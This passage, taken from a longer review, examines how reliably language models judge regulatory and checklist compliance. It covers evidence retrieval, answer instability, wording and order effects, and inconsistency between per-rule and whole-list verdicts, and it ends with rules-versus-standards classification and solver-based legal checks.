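| Direct | 5 of 800 characters | about 50 | 58 | about 96 |
| Direct | 5 of 3,000 characters | about 46 | 43 | about 74 |
| With examples | 4 of 800 characters | 64 | 25 | 58 |
| With examples | 4 of 3,000 characters | 54 | 33 | 45 |

With the direct prompt and short passages, GPT-4 flagged more than half of the compliant controls, mostly because it reported no evidence. Longer passages reduced these false alarms, but much of the evidence must already have been in the short ones, where GPT-4 had failed to recognise it as an answer to the control. With worked examples, it reported "no evidence" far less often even though it received slightly less text. It also caught more violations, so it had not simply become lenient.

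The two findings are consistent because extra text helps a judge that lacks criteria for what counts as evidence, by offering more chances of an obvious match. Once the judge has those criteria, the extra text mainly adds distractions. Roman and colleagues could not detect this with their measure of the search, because they counted every "no evidence" verdict as a failure to retrieve the right passage. To tell whether the search or the judge is at fault, a team has to read some of the retrieved passages.

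The first finding is also less general than the researchers suggest. With the direct prompt and five passages, Gemini Flash's F1 for the "non-compliant" class rose from 11 with 200-character passages to 30 with 1,600-character passages, then fell to 5 at 3,000 characters. Gemini Pro's F1 was highest with the shortest passages. The second round changed both the prompt and the number of passages, so there is no result for the direct prompt with four passages to compare it with.

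Lall and Liu (2025), in *Prompt-and-Check*, also found that selecting text carefully helps. They used language models to check whether ship's officers in a simulator had followed a communication checklist, such as telling port control about an engine failure. Llama 3 8B judged 26.9% of items correctly when given the whole transcript and 93.6% when software first selected utterances by time and meaning. The 26.9% is suspiciously low for yes-or-no questions, since reversing every answer would give 73%. Irrelevant text alone would push the model towards guessing, so unreadable replies or a strong bias towards one answer probably explain part of the gap.

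GPT-4's best F1 in *CTRAG* was 78.0, against 58.1 for a judge that flags every control. Gemini Pro's F1 with the longest passages was 56.0, below that baseline. The gain from worked examples may be overstated, because Roman and colleagues wrote the examples after studying the models' errors and the analysts' comments on these same documents. They also did not measure how often two analysts would agree, so we don't know how many of the 25 remaining false alarms a second analyst would have agreed with.

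### Scoring the justification

A correct verdict can rest on a bad argument, so some researchers have a judge assess the argument. Xu, Arodi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging by the Rules* for the statements that companies must publish about slavery in their supply chains. One model decides whether a sentence from a statement meets a criterion of the Australian Modern Slavery Act and explains why. A second model, the judge, compares that explanation with key rules that experts derived from the Act and gives a score from 0 to 1 for accuracy, clarity, fidelity to the rules, consistency, use of evidence and signs of self-checking.

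Xu and colleagues used these scores as a reward to train a small model with three billion parameters. Its F1 for sentences that meet the criterion averaged 0.639 over nine criteria, compared with 0.617 for GPT-4o with worked examples and 0.559 for the small model trained without the judge. The lead over GPT-4o comes entirely from one criterion, the description of risks, where the small model scored 0.712 and GPT-4o scored 0.450. On the other eight, GPT-4o averages 0.638 and the small model 0.630. The comparison with the version trained without the judge is also uneven, because that version trained for at most 2,000 steps and the final model trained for 5,000 more.

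The judge gave the trained model's explanations an average score of 0.74 and GPT-4o's 0.53. This is a weak test, because training had optimised the model for that judge's scores. Xu and colleagues therefore asked five volunteers to compare 54 pairs of explanations without knowing which model wrote them. The volunteers preferred the trained model's explanation in 200 of 270 votes. Two volunteers had some knowledge of the subject, but none of the five was an expert.

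Xu and colleagues report that the judge and the volunteers preferred the same model on seven of nine criteria. But the judge preferred the trained model on all nine, so any judge that always favoured that model would have agreed with the volunteers equally often. The judge's figures for the two models differed most on remediation, which concerns what a company does for victims or after violations (0.68 for the trained model and 0.28 for GPT-4o). On that criterion the volunteers preferred GPT-4o, which also had the higher F1 (0.601 to 0.570).

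Direct comparisons with legal experts are small, and their results are mixed. In *EADC* (2026), a model's scores for 36 answers to compliance questions correlated at 0.81 with a legal expert's and were only slightly higher on average. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had models judge whether extracted passages justified the outcome of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement with one expert was mostly only fair (kappa between 0.2 and 0.4), and with 30 documents the estimates are too uncertain to rely on. Unlike the expert's judgments, the models' often changed across different sets of passages from the same case.

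### Where experts and models disagree

Much of the disagreement in these studies is about how to judge an article or document that omits relevant information. Under the CONSORT checklist, authors should report important changes to a trial's methods. When an article mentioned none, the models in He and colleagues' study typically answered "not applicable", while the experts answered "non-compliant" because the authors should have addressed the point. A reader who didn't know the experts' convention could defend either answer. *CTRAG* counts missing evidence as a violation, while Kim and colleagues' checklists for privacy law do the opposite. Stating the default in the prompt would remove this source of disagreement, but it wouldn't solve the harder problem of noticing that something is missing.

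*ContextLens* (2026) tested models on the harder problem of identifying facts missing from cases, using the GDPR and the AI Act. Its results are better evidence that the reported gaps were real than that the models found all of them. The models' kappa with human experts was above 0.9, but on the GDPR the agreement among the three models was only 0.21. If each model had nearly matched the same independent list of missing facts, the models would also have nearly matched one another. The experts probably inspected each model's findings instead of drawing up their own, and a reader who sees a plausible gap on a list will tend to accept it.

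Experts and models also disagree about indirect compliance, where a supplier meets a requirement on the organisation's behalf. In *CTRAG*, the analysts counted some controls as met because a supplier, such as a cloud provider, met the requirement, but the models flagged them because the organisation did not meet it directly. Worked examples taught the models the analysts' rule, but the rule cannot be inferred from the text of a control, and another firm's analysts might first ask for the supplier's certificate or contract. The disagreement is about policy, so someone has to decide on a rule before the model can apply it.

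Experts also disagree about how to apply vague terms. In *AIReg-Bench*, the annotators disagreed most about the articles on data and on accuracy and security. One gave the traffic-safety system a 2, explaining that the article on data has few "brightline requirements", which made a 1 hard to justify. Another called the provider's remedy insufficient but still gave a 3. The two read the facts in much the same way but translated them into scores differently.

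Coarser scales hide some of this disagreement. In the study of economic evaluations, reducing the four-point ratings to yes or no raised the highest kappa for an item from 0.43 to 0.76. In the STROBE study, the models agreed completely with all the human reviewers on standard formatting items, but Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with the senior reviewer was worse than chance (AC1 = −0.25) on whether an article dealt properly with participants who dropped out.

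Rewording ambiguous checklist items can also improve agreement between models and people. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) treats disagreement between the two as a sign that an item is ambiguous, and agreement rose after the researchers revised such items. However, revision may shift an item towards what a model can easily check and away from its intended meaning. In *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026), an audit of the scripts that automate software projects, GPT-5 settled disputes among several models and agreed with experts on 87% of 79 sampled items, but 43% of the disputed cases still needed human review, and they clustered around a few recurring themes.

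Exceptions and alternatives cause trouble even when the rule is precise. Under the Australian Act, a statement covering several companies needs approval from each company's board or from the board of a parent that controls them. If neither is practicable, one company's board can approve it, with an explanation. One statement in Xu and colleagues' data was approved "by the boards of the three reporting entities". The trained model classified this as meeting the criterion, but the label in the answer key is "no". The passage as a whole seems to satisfy the first alternative, and the key may reflect only which of its sentences the annotators had to label.

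The judge gave the explanation 0.5, partly because the explanation did not discuss the other two alternatives, which matter only if the first one fails. The judge's instructions require an explanation to mention every relevant rule, which can penalise an argument that correctly stops early. An operator could avoid this by listing the alternatives in order in the prompt and telling the judge to stop at the first one that applies.

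## Tests of consistency: repetition, wording, order and number of rules

An operator can test a judge's consistency without knowing the correct verdicts by changing something that should not affect them, such as the order of the rules, and counting how many verdicts change. When a verdict flips, either the original or the new one must be wrong, but a verdict that stays the same can also be wrong.

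### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models from 2024 the same 500 legal questions 20 times each. The questions came from US federal appeals cases in which one judge dissented, so both sides had a serious argument. The researchers had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, summarise each case in five paragraphs, with the names changed and equally strong arguments for each party. The three models then reasoned step by step about which party should win. They were run at a temperature of zero, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

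| Model | Questions with mixed answers | Disagreement between two runs (limits) | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 1–6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4–23% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 5–27% | 46.4% |

A question counts as mixed if even one of the 20 answers differs from the rest, which makes the models look less consistent than they would in ordinary use. When 19 answers favour one party and one favours the other, two runs picked at random disagree only 10% of the time. The lower limit in the third column assumes that every mixed question split 19 to 1, and the upper limit assumes that every one split 10 to 10. GPT-4o and Gemini had many questions close to 19 to 1, so their true figures are probably well below the upper limit.

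A model may not repeat itself exactly, even at a temperature of zero. One possible reason, according to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, is that the provider's computers may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding then gives slightly different totals. That difference can tip a close choice between two words, and the rest of the analysis can follow from the word chosen.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one free-speech case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models' answers on that point varied between runs. If close questions were the main cause of mixed answers, the three models should have given them on the same questions. All three did so on only 24 questions, compared with about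 12 expected by chance, and the correlations between their stability scores were between 0.12 and 0.18. Mixed answers from one model are therefore a poor guide to how difficult a case is in general.

Measurements on newer models are less detailed. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also ran o1 on 50 of the questions and got mixed answers on 14, although its temperature is fixed at 1. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, report that four open models repeated at least 98% of their verdicts on whether an answer met a given criterion. However, they say all their evaluations used a setting in which the model always picks the most probable word, which removes most of the variation a repetition test is meant to detect. Their criteria were also narrower than the question of who should win a lawsuit.

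### What a sampling vote repairs

Taking a majority vote over several runs makes verdicts easier to reproduce, especially when the judge's verdict rarely varies. If a judge gives one verdict in 95% of runs, two single runs disagree 9.5% of the time, but two votes of five runs disagree 0.2% of the time. If it gives that verdict in 70% of runs, voting reduces disagreement only from 42% to 27%. The split is worth recording because a result of 3 to 2 alerts the operator to an item on which the model's verdict may change from run to run.

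Voting helps accuracy much less. It can change the verdict only on questions with mixed answers. When the majority answer to such a question is right, a single run is already right at least half the time, so voting raises the chance of a correct verdict by at most 50 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave mixed answers to 10.6% of questions, so a vote over all 20 runs could raise its agreement with the courts by at most 5.3 percentage points, from 52.9% to 58.2%, or lower it by up to the same amount. On the other 89.4% of questions, all 20 answers were the same, so repeating the question would not correct any errors.

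The court's decision is a weak standard for judging the models' answers here, because the judges were split and had the full record, while the models had only a five-paragraph summary. The models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers, much more often than they agreed with the courts. This may be because the summaries favoured one side in some cases, or because the models weigh arguments in similar ways.

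### Asking the question another way

US judges often interpret a contract or law by considering how ordinary speakers would understand its words, and one federal judge has consulted chatbots for this purpose. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's answer depends on the form of the question. They gave 138 insurance scenarios to GPT-4 and 14 open models with at most 70 billion parameters each, and asked whether the policy covered the loss. In one scenario, a policy covers car accessories "while in or on the car", and an accident damages the driver's satellite navigation device.

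The researchers asked about each scenario in nine ways. The table shows how often each way of asking produced a minority verdict, meaning one that differed from the verdict the same model gave for that scenario in most of the nine. The percentages cover all 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

| Form of the question | Minority verdicts |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
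| Is John not covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A, not covered; B, covered | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | 24% |
| Choose: A, covered; B, not covered | 39% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | 44% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | 61% |

Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario gave the same verdict under all nine forms. That figure exaggerates the inconsistency of the best model, GPT-4, which gave the same verdict under at least seven forms for 125 of the 138 scenarios. Even so, 18% of GPT-4's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same scenario. If each scenario has one right answer, at least 18% of GPT-4's verdicts must be wrong, and at least 32% of the verdicts from all 15 models together.

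Some of the small models gave verdicts that hardly depended on the scenario. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model answered "covered" for all 138 scenarios when the question was a plain yes or no, and on 129 of them its verdicts across the nine forms of the question split 5 to 4. A model that always answered "yes", or "A" when given letters, would produce exactly that split. Such a model would look perfectly consistent in a repetition test, and only a change of wording would reveal the problem.

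For a conformance judge, the equivalent test is to ask both "does it comply?" and "does it violate?" about the same item. A judge that leans towards "yes" would pass the item under the first question and flag it under the second. There is little direct evidence on this pair of questions, and the closest substitute is the insurance experiment. When the statement presented for agreement changed from "covered" to "not covered", the share of scenarios that the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models judged as covered shifted by 44 and 46 percentage points.

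An operator can ask the model both whether an item complies with a rule and whether it violates the rule, then check the items in a sample that get the same answer to both questions. Two "yes" answers contradict each other, but two "no" answers may be legitimate, because a record with missing evidence might show neither compliance nor a violation. If the prompt offers "cannot be determined" as an answer, records with missing evidence no longer look like inconsistencies.

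These figures are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current reasoning model. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond text prediction and basic instruction-following, and they took the verdict from the probabilities of the first word, so the models could not reason before answering. Some of the questions are also hard for people, especially "do you disagree that John is not covered?" An operator would have no reason to phrase a question that way, but a compliance rule may contain a similar double negative, such as "no data may be kept unless the customer has not objected".

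The wording also affected how well the verdicts matched those of ordinary people. About 30 people had judged each scenario in an earlier study. With the plain yes-or-no question, GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's verdict for 83% of the scenarios, compared with 61% for a rule that always predicts "covered". The researchers chose the probability cut-off using the human answers, so 83% somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. The instruction-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters matched people moderately well on the same question, but with some wordings that included a negation, its probabilities were negatively correlated with the human verdicts.

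### Changing the order

Position bias is best known from pairwise judging. If a judge prefers the answer shown first, and then prefers the other answer when the operator swaps their order, the position decided the result. Yu and colleagues cite research on 12 judges and more than 100,000 evaluations in which each model had its own stable bias. Operators usually run both orders and accept a preference only if it is the same in both.

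A conformance verdict concerns a single item, so there are no two answers to swap, and the figures from pairwise comparisons do not apply. The order of the verdict labels, the rules and the retrieved passages could still affect the verdict, but there is little evidence on any of the three.

The counts of minority verdicts in the insurance experiment imply that changing "yes or no" to "no or yes" reversed between 4% and 22% of verdicts, and that swapping the two lettered statements reversed between 15% and 63%. Letters may make the problem worse because a model can be biased towards "A" whatever it stands for. Labels such as "conforms" and "violates" avoid this, although a model could still be biased towards the one listed first.

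Yu and colleagues tested the order of rules by shuffling lists of up to ten criteria for judging medical advice. The model marked every criterion on a list as "met" or "not met" in a single reply. Shuffling changed 10% to 11% of the verdicts for three Qwen3 models and 22% for Llama 3.1 8B. All the verdicts on a conversation stayed the same in at most 42% of cases. Adding criteria from unrelated conversations had an effect of about the same size. The test set had only 50 conversations, so small differences between the models could be due to chance.

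The order of the rules can matter because the model's analysis of the first rule is part of its input when it writes about the second. Role-played agents are not independent for the same reason. In ten examples that Yu and colleagues examined, Qwen3-14B directed an average of about 17% of its attention to the first rule's analysis while writing about the second. This shows that the model's calculations drew on the first analysis, but it doesn't prove that the first analysis changed the second verdict.

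There is hardly any evidence on how the order of retrieved passages affects conformance verdicts. An operator can measure the effect by shuffling the passages and counting how many verdicts change. If the order of the passages or the rules turns out to matter, a sampling vote could use a different order for each call. This would at least vary the order effect, which is repeated in every call when the text stays the same.

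### Adding more rules

Compliance lists can be long, and putting all the rules in one call is cheaper than making a call for each. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested whether the two methods lead to the same verdict. They used 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, ranging from "Do not encourage self-harm" to "Be warm". The test items were 500 exchanges between a user and an AI assistant.

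Six judges assessed every exchange: Olmo 3 32B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Muse Glimmer 30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They judged each rule in a separate call and the whole list in another call, and the researchers repeated every call five times. The possible answers to whether the reply violated the rules were "yes", "unsure" and "no", which count as 1, ½ and 0. For an exchange s and a list of rules C, the judge is inconsistent if

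Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s), taken over every rule c in C

Y_C(s) is the verdict on the whole list, and Y_c(s) is the separate verdict on one rule. The maximum is used because violating one rule violates the list. If no rule gets a "yes" but at least one gets an "unsure", the verdict on the list should be "unsure".

In one exchange, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant answers that it generally is, gives a dose and suggests trying it for a few weeks. When given only the rule against giving regulated advice, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this answer broke it, but when given all 57 rules, it found no violations.

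Liao and colleagues drew random subsets of the rules to see how inconsistency changes with the length of the list. It rose for all six judges, from roughly 10–30% of the exchanges with two rules, depending on the model, to 40–80% with all 57.

When Liao and colleagues required a verdict on every rule in the same reply as the overall verdict, the overall verdict almost always matched the individual ones, so the judges were able to combine their verdicts. However, they judged the same rule differently in a list than alone. Depending on the judge, the rate at which it found violations differed significantly between the two settings for 65% to 79% of the rules, and it was almost always lower in the list.

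Many of the largest shifts were on style rules, such as being concise, creative or warm. But the leniency also affected rules that OpenAI does not allow users or developers to override, including one on preventing imminent harm. In another exchange, a passenger who feels "a bit buzzed" asks whether to take over from a drunker driver, and the assistant answers yes. When GPT-OSS 120B judged only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it reasoned at length that the advice could encourage drunk driving and flagged it. When it judged that rule as part of the list, it gave the rule a line or two and called the advice safe.

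The same leniency may partly explain why judges passed so many omissions when He and colleagues gave them 37 reporting items at once.

### Noise or leniency

Some of the rise in inconsistency with the number of rules could be noise, since false alarms add up over separate calls. With 57 rules, if a judge made a random false alarm on 5% of separate calls and none when it saw the whole list, it would be inconsistent on about 95% of conforming items.

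Liao and colleagues made two checks. In the first, they measured how often each method disagrees with itself from one run to the next, and averaged the two rates to get a baseline. They show that

expected inconsistency = baseline + ½ Σ (fⱼ − mⱼ)²

where fⱼ is the probability that the whole-list verdict is j (yes, unsure or no) and mⱼ is the probability that the combined separate verdict is j. The baseline stayed low and roughly constant as the list grew, while inconsistency rose.

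That check can understate the effect of noise. In the example with 5% random false alarms, the combined verdict is "yes" in nearly every run, so repeated runs rarely differ. The baseline would be only about 5%, even though noise causes all of the inconsistency.

In the second check, Liao and colleagues addressed this problem by taking the majority verdict over the five runs for each rule before combining the rules. In the example, a majority of the five runs would wrongly flag a given rule only 0.1% of the time, and inconsistency would fall from 95% to about 6%. In the actual data, inconsistency hardly changed, so random slips can explain only a small part of the rise.

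Differences that recur in every run can still add up. If only one judge flags a reply as insufficiently curious, and does so in every run, voting across runs does not remove the flag, and a longer list of rules creates more chances for such flags. Inconsistency would then grow with the number of rules even if a longer list did not make the judge more lenient on any of them.

Yu and colleagues' figures for medical advice fit this explanation. The figures compare verdicts from calls that covered one criterion with verdicts from calls that covered several. The last column shows how often all the verdicts would agree if disagreements on different criteria were independent.

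| Judge | Criteria in one call | Agreement per criterion | All criteria agree | Expected from multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 2 | 89.5% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 88.2% | 60.0% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 88.4% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 79.7% | 62.7% | 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 74.9% | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 73.3% | 9.4% | 8.3% |

For Qwen3-32B, agreement on each criterion barely changed between two and eight criteria. Complete agreement fell steeply, by almost exactly the amount expected from multiplying the agreement rates for the individual criteria. Llama's verdicts on individual criteria became less consistent in longer lists, but multiplication still explains most of its fall in complete agreement. On a second set of questions, where the models gave scores from 0 to 4 instead of one of two verdicts, agreement per criterion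 fell for all four models, by 5 to 8 percentage points between two and eight criteria.

The rise from two rules to 57 is therefore weak evidence that each additional rule makes a judge more lenient. The rule-by-rule comparison is stronger evidence that the full list has this effect, because it compares the same rule in two settings and does not take a maximum over rules. If the shifts came from unstable borderline verdicts, they would go in both directions, but nearly all the significant ones were towards leniency. However, Liao and colleagues report this comparison only for the full list of 57, so it does not show whether a list of five would have a similar effect.

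### Which of the two verdicts is right

When the two methods disagree, the separate verdict is not always the better one, because rules often qualify each other. For example, a judge that considers only brevity may flag a long answer that a rule on thoroughness justifies. Lawyers likewise read a statute as a whole, because a clause that forbids something may have its exception several pages later. Liao and colleagues supplied any rules that the rule in question explicitly mentioned, but regulations also contain exceptions that the main clause does not mention.

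*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for separate calls. The researchers tested judges on whether a model's reply met a particular requirement in the user's instructions, and scored the verdicts against reference labels. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on met requirements and the accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Reasons before the verdict | One requirement per call | All requirements in one call |
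|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | No | 69.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 77.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 75.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 82.2% | 70.4% |

Separate calls were better than a single call by 7 to 12 points, and reasoning before the verdict added 7 to 9 points with either method. Used alone, the two changes helped Qwen about equally, but separate calls helped GPT-4.1 more than reasoning did.

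Pan and colleagues' test set favours separate calls. They had four models judge all the requirements in one call and kept only those on which the models disagreed, which selects cases that are hard to judge in that format. They then produced the labels by having models re-examine these cases with written reasons, one requirement at a time. Two human annotators agreed with 85% of the labels in a sample of 160, so the labels are reasonable, but the gap between the methods would probably be smaller on ordinary items.

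For regulations, checking each rule in a separate call is safer when a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. However, this takes more calls, and each call needs the definitions and exceptions that apply to its rule. An operator with labelled items can compare this method with checking all the rules in one call, and see which is right where they differ. Without labels, a person can read a few dozen of the disagreements, which is much less work than labelling every item.

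### Prompts that make the judge check every rule

Liao and colleagues tried three prompts for judging the whole list. The first asked only for the overall verdict. The second told the judge to go through the rules one by one but to print only the overall verdict. The third required it to print a verdict on every rule. The table shows the share of exchanges in which the overall verdict and the separate verdicts were inconsistent.

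| Judge | Overall verdict only | Checks each rule, prints overall verdict | Prints a verdict on every rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 75.1% | 72.4% | 65.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.8% | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 44.2% | 38.2% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.6% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 58.6% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Compared with the first prompt, forcing a verdict on every rule made Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna more consistent, made Muse Glimmer and Claude less consistent, and left Gemma unchanged. The milder second prompt did not raise consistency for any judge and significantly lowered it for three. A printed verdict on every rule still shows that the judge skipped none, but GPT-OSS's treatment of the drunk-driving exchange shows that a judge can address a rule with little reasoning.

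Ranking the rules also had mixed effects. When Liao and colleagues restored OpenAI's five levels of authority and explained which rules override which, three judges became more consistent and two, again Muse Glimmer and Claude, became less so. Even when the researchers counted missed violations only for the 20 highest-ranked rules, every judge was inconsistent on at least 20% of the exchanges.

### Training the judge

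Training had a larger effect than prompting. Liao and colleagues trained Gemma 4 31B by rewarding it when its verdict on the whole list matched the combination of its earlier separate verdicts. On exchanges not seen in training, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The model changed 36.4% of its whole-list verdicts and only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it mostly learned to follow its separate verdicts. Its reasoning about the list also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

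The same method can make a judge more consistent without making it useful. After training, the smaller Qwen3-8B was also much more consistent, but it answered "yes, violated" for almost every exchange. With 57 rules, at least one separate verdict is usually a "yes", so the overall verdict of a judge that flags everything will usually match its separate verdicts. An operator who looked only at the consistency score would miss this problem, but would see it immediately by checking the share of items that the judge flags.

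Yu and colleagues used a similar method to train four models towards the verdicts they gave in separate calls. For Qwen3-8B, agreement between verdicts from joint and separate calls rose from 81.9% to 87.4% on medical advice, but agreement between its joint-call verdicts and the reference verdicts from GPT-4.1 fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Both figures rose for Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so the drop does not prove that Qwen3-8B became less accurate, but it is a reason to check accuracy after any training for consistency.

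### Rewriting the rules

Liao and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and changed the rules. In their system, one agent invents exchanges on which different readings of the rules lead to different verdicts, and another rewrites the rules to remove the ambiguity. They ran the system ten times, took the two rule lists with the best training scores, and tested them on 500 new exchanges. The rewritten lists made the judge consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of exchanges where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4.0% where it had been consistent. The system used Gemma 4 31B for every role, including the judge, so other judges may benefit less.

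Some of the changes are ones a careful editor would make. For example, "Be warm" became an instruction to use a friendly and empathetic tone unless the user's request or a requested persona indicates otherwise. A judge that sees only this rule therefore no longer has to flag a reply that is blunt because the user asked for bluntness. Compliance teams could likewise write down the exceptions that experienced assessors apply without mentioning them.

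Both rewritten lists also introduced rules about which other rules take priority. One puts the user's explicit instructions first and the safety and legal rules second. Liao and colleagues consider this a valid reading of their simplified list, which had no ranking. In OpenAI's original, however, users cannot override the top-level rules, which include several on safety. A similar rewrite of a compliance list could place a customer's instructions above a legal duty and still improve the consistency score. Liao and colleagues therefore want people to check every rewritten list. For a regulation, the checker has to know which duties allow exceptions.

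## Which requirements a fixed check can settle and which need judgment

Some requirements do not need a language model as judge. If a regulation requires a company to keep its logs for 24 months, a few lines of code can check the dates. But code cannot check a requirement that a disclosure be "adequate", because someone has to decide what counts as adequate. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) uses these two clauses to separate requirements that a fixed procedure can check from those that need interpretation.

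Legal theorists call the log clause a rule and the disclosure clause a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before anyone acts, whereas a court or regulator sets a standard's content afterwards, when assessing what someone did. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question. A tax code with hundreds of exceptions can consist entirely of rules, and a single word such as "adequate" can be a standard, so a requirement's length is a poor guide to whether a program can check it.

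Replacing a standard with a rule makes checking easier but changes the requirement. If the law required disclosures to be at least 200 words long instead of adequate, a long, useless disclosure would pass and a short, clear one would fail.

Many obligations require both a fixed check and judgment. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgment. A program that only looked for the mention of a conflict would miss violations, and nobody would notice because its verdicts would look like any others. Asking a language model to compare the dates is a less serious mistake, which adds an unnecessary call and a small risk of error.

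### Whether models can sort the requirements

An operator with thousands of requirements might ask a language model which ones a program can check. Rhodes tested this on 832 conditions from six collections: the EU AI Act, guidance from the US brokerage regulator FINRA, the operating rules of an AI credit agent, a synthetic set and two sets of clear cases. Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B labelled each condition as checkable or needing judgment. Across several versions of the instructions and rewordings of the conditions, they produced about 22,000 labels.

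Pairs of models agreed almost perfectly on the clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99. On the 231 conditions from the AI Act and FINRA, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Llama and GPT-4o erred in opposite directions. Llama labelled 37% of the conditions that need judgment as checkable, while GPT-4o labelled 74% of the checkable ones as needing judgment. Claude Sonnet was closer to Llama, and Claude Opus was closer to GPT-4o.

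The lowest kappa, between GPT-4o and Llama, makes the two models look more different than they are. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, and Llama called 145 checkable, including 39 of GPT-4o's 41. With totals so far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.23. The two models mostly agree on which conditions are the most mechanical, but Llama has a lower threshold for calling a condition checkable. The choice of model still matters because an operator would automate about three and a half times as many checks with Llama as with GPT-4o.

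The error rates are less certain than the kappas because only the error rates depend on reference labels. A language model assigned those labels for the AI Act and FINRA conditions, so an "error" there is a disagreement with that model.

Rhodes also tested whether vague instructions caused the disagreement by adding a four-step procedure, five rules for borderline cases and eight worked examples. With these longer instructions, the share of conditions on which the four models disagreed fell from 65% to 34% for the AI Act and from 52% to 32% for FINRA. But of the 71 conditions on which the models became unanimous, their label matched the reference on only 41 (57.7%), compared with 88.8% of those on which they had already been unanimous with the shorter instructions.

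The 71 conditions were harder to begin with, so it is fairer to compare the models' results with their own under the shorter instructions, when their majority label matched the reference on 35 of the 71. The longer instructions therefore gained six matches at most, and they removed the disagreement that could have alerted an operator to the 30 labels that did not match. Labelling all 71 as checkable would have matched the reference on 53. When Rhodes replaced the eight examples with eight equally correct ones, the models became unanimous on a partly different set of conditions and matched the reference on 75.9% of that set.

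In a smaller sample, one person sorted 53 FINRA rules without seeing the models' answers. Agreement among the models was again low, with a kappa of 0.34 to 0.48, but this time all four erred in the same direction. They were too cautious, labelling 45% to 85% of the checkable rules as needing judgment. These were whole rules rather than single conditions, and a whole rule is more likely to contain something that needs judgment. The sample supports the finding that models disagree, but it doesn't show that any model leans the same way on all material. With only one annotator, it also can't show how often two people would sort the rules alike.

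### From a clause to a formula to a verdict

When a requirement is a rule, a language model can translate it into code or logic and leave the verdict to a program. Kim and colleagues' executable checklists work this way. Other systems use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once. In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2025) applied a solver to 87 cases in which Taiwan's financial regulator had imposed penalties.

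One case concerns an insurer that was short of capital. Taiwan's Insurance Act and its enforcement rules sort insurers into four levels by the ratio of their own capital to their risk-based capital. An insurer with a ratio of at least 50% but below 150% is at level 3 and must take certain corrective measures. In simplified form, the model's translation for a level 3 insurer is:

level 3 ⟺ 50 ≤ ratio < 150

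measures taken ⟺ plan submitted ∧ plan executed ∧ person removed ∧ asset approved

penalty ⟺ level 3 ∧ ¬ measures taken

The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and ⟺ means the two sides are true in exactly the same circumstances. The model also translated the facts of the case, which were that the insurer's ratio was 111.09% and that the insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not executed it.

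The solver then received the legal formulas, the facts and the statement that no penalty was due, and found that they could not all be true. The ratio put the insurer at level 3, and "measures taken" was false because the insurer had not executed the plan, so a penalty was due. The solver also listed the conflicting formulas, which shows an auditor where the verdict came from. If the formulas and the facts are right, the verdict is right, and it will be the same on every run.

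The case description does not mention the removal of a person or the approval of an asset. Hsia and colleagues leave such unstated facts open, so the solver can set them to true or false. This did not affect the verdict, because the unexecuted plan was enough for a penalty. But when they had the solver find the smallest change that would make the insurer compliant, the result was to execute the plan. Under the formulas, that is enough only if the insurer has also taken the other two measures. The solver could set those to true even if the insurer had not taken them, so an insurer that executed the plan could still be in breach.

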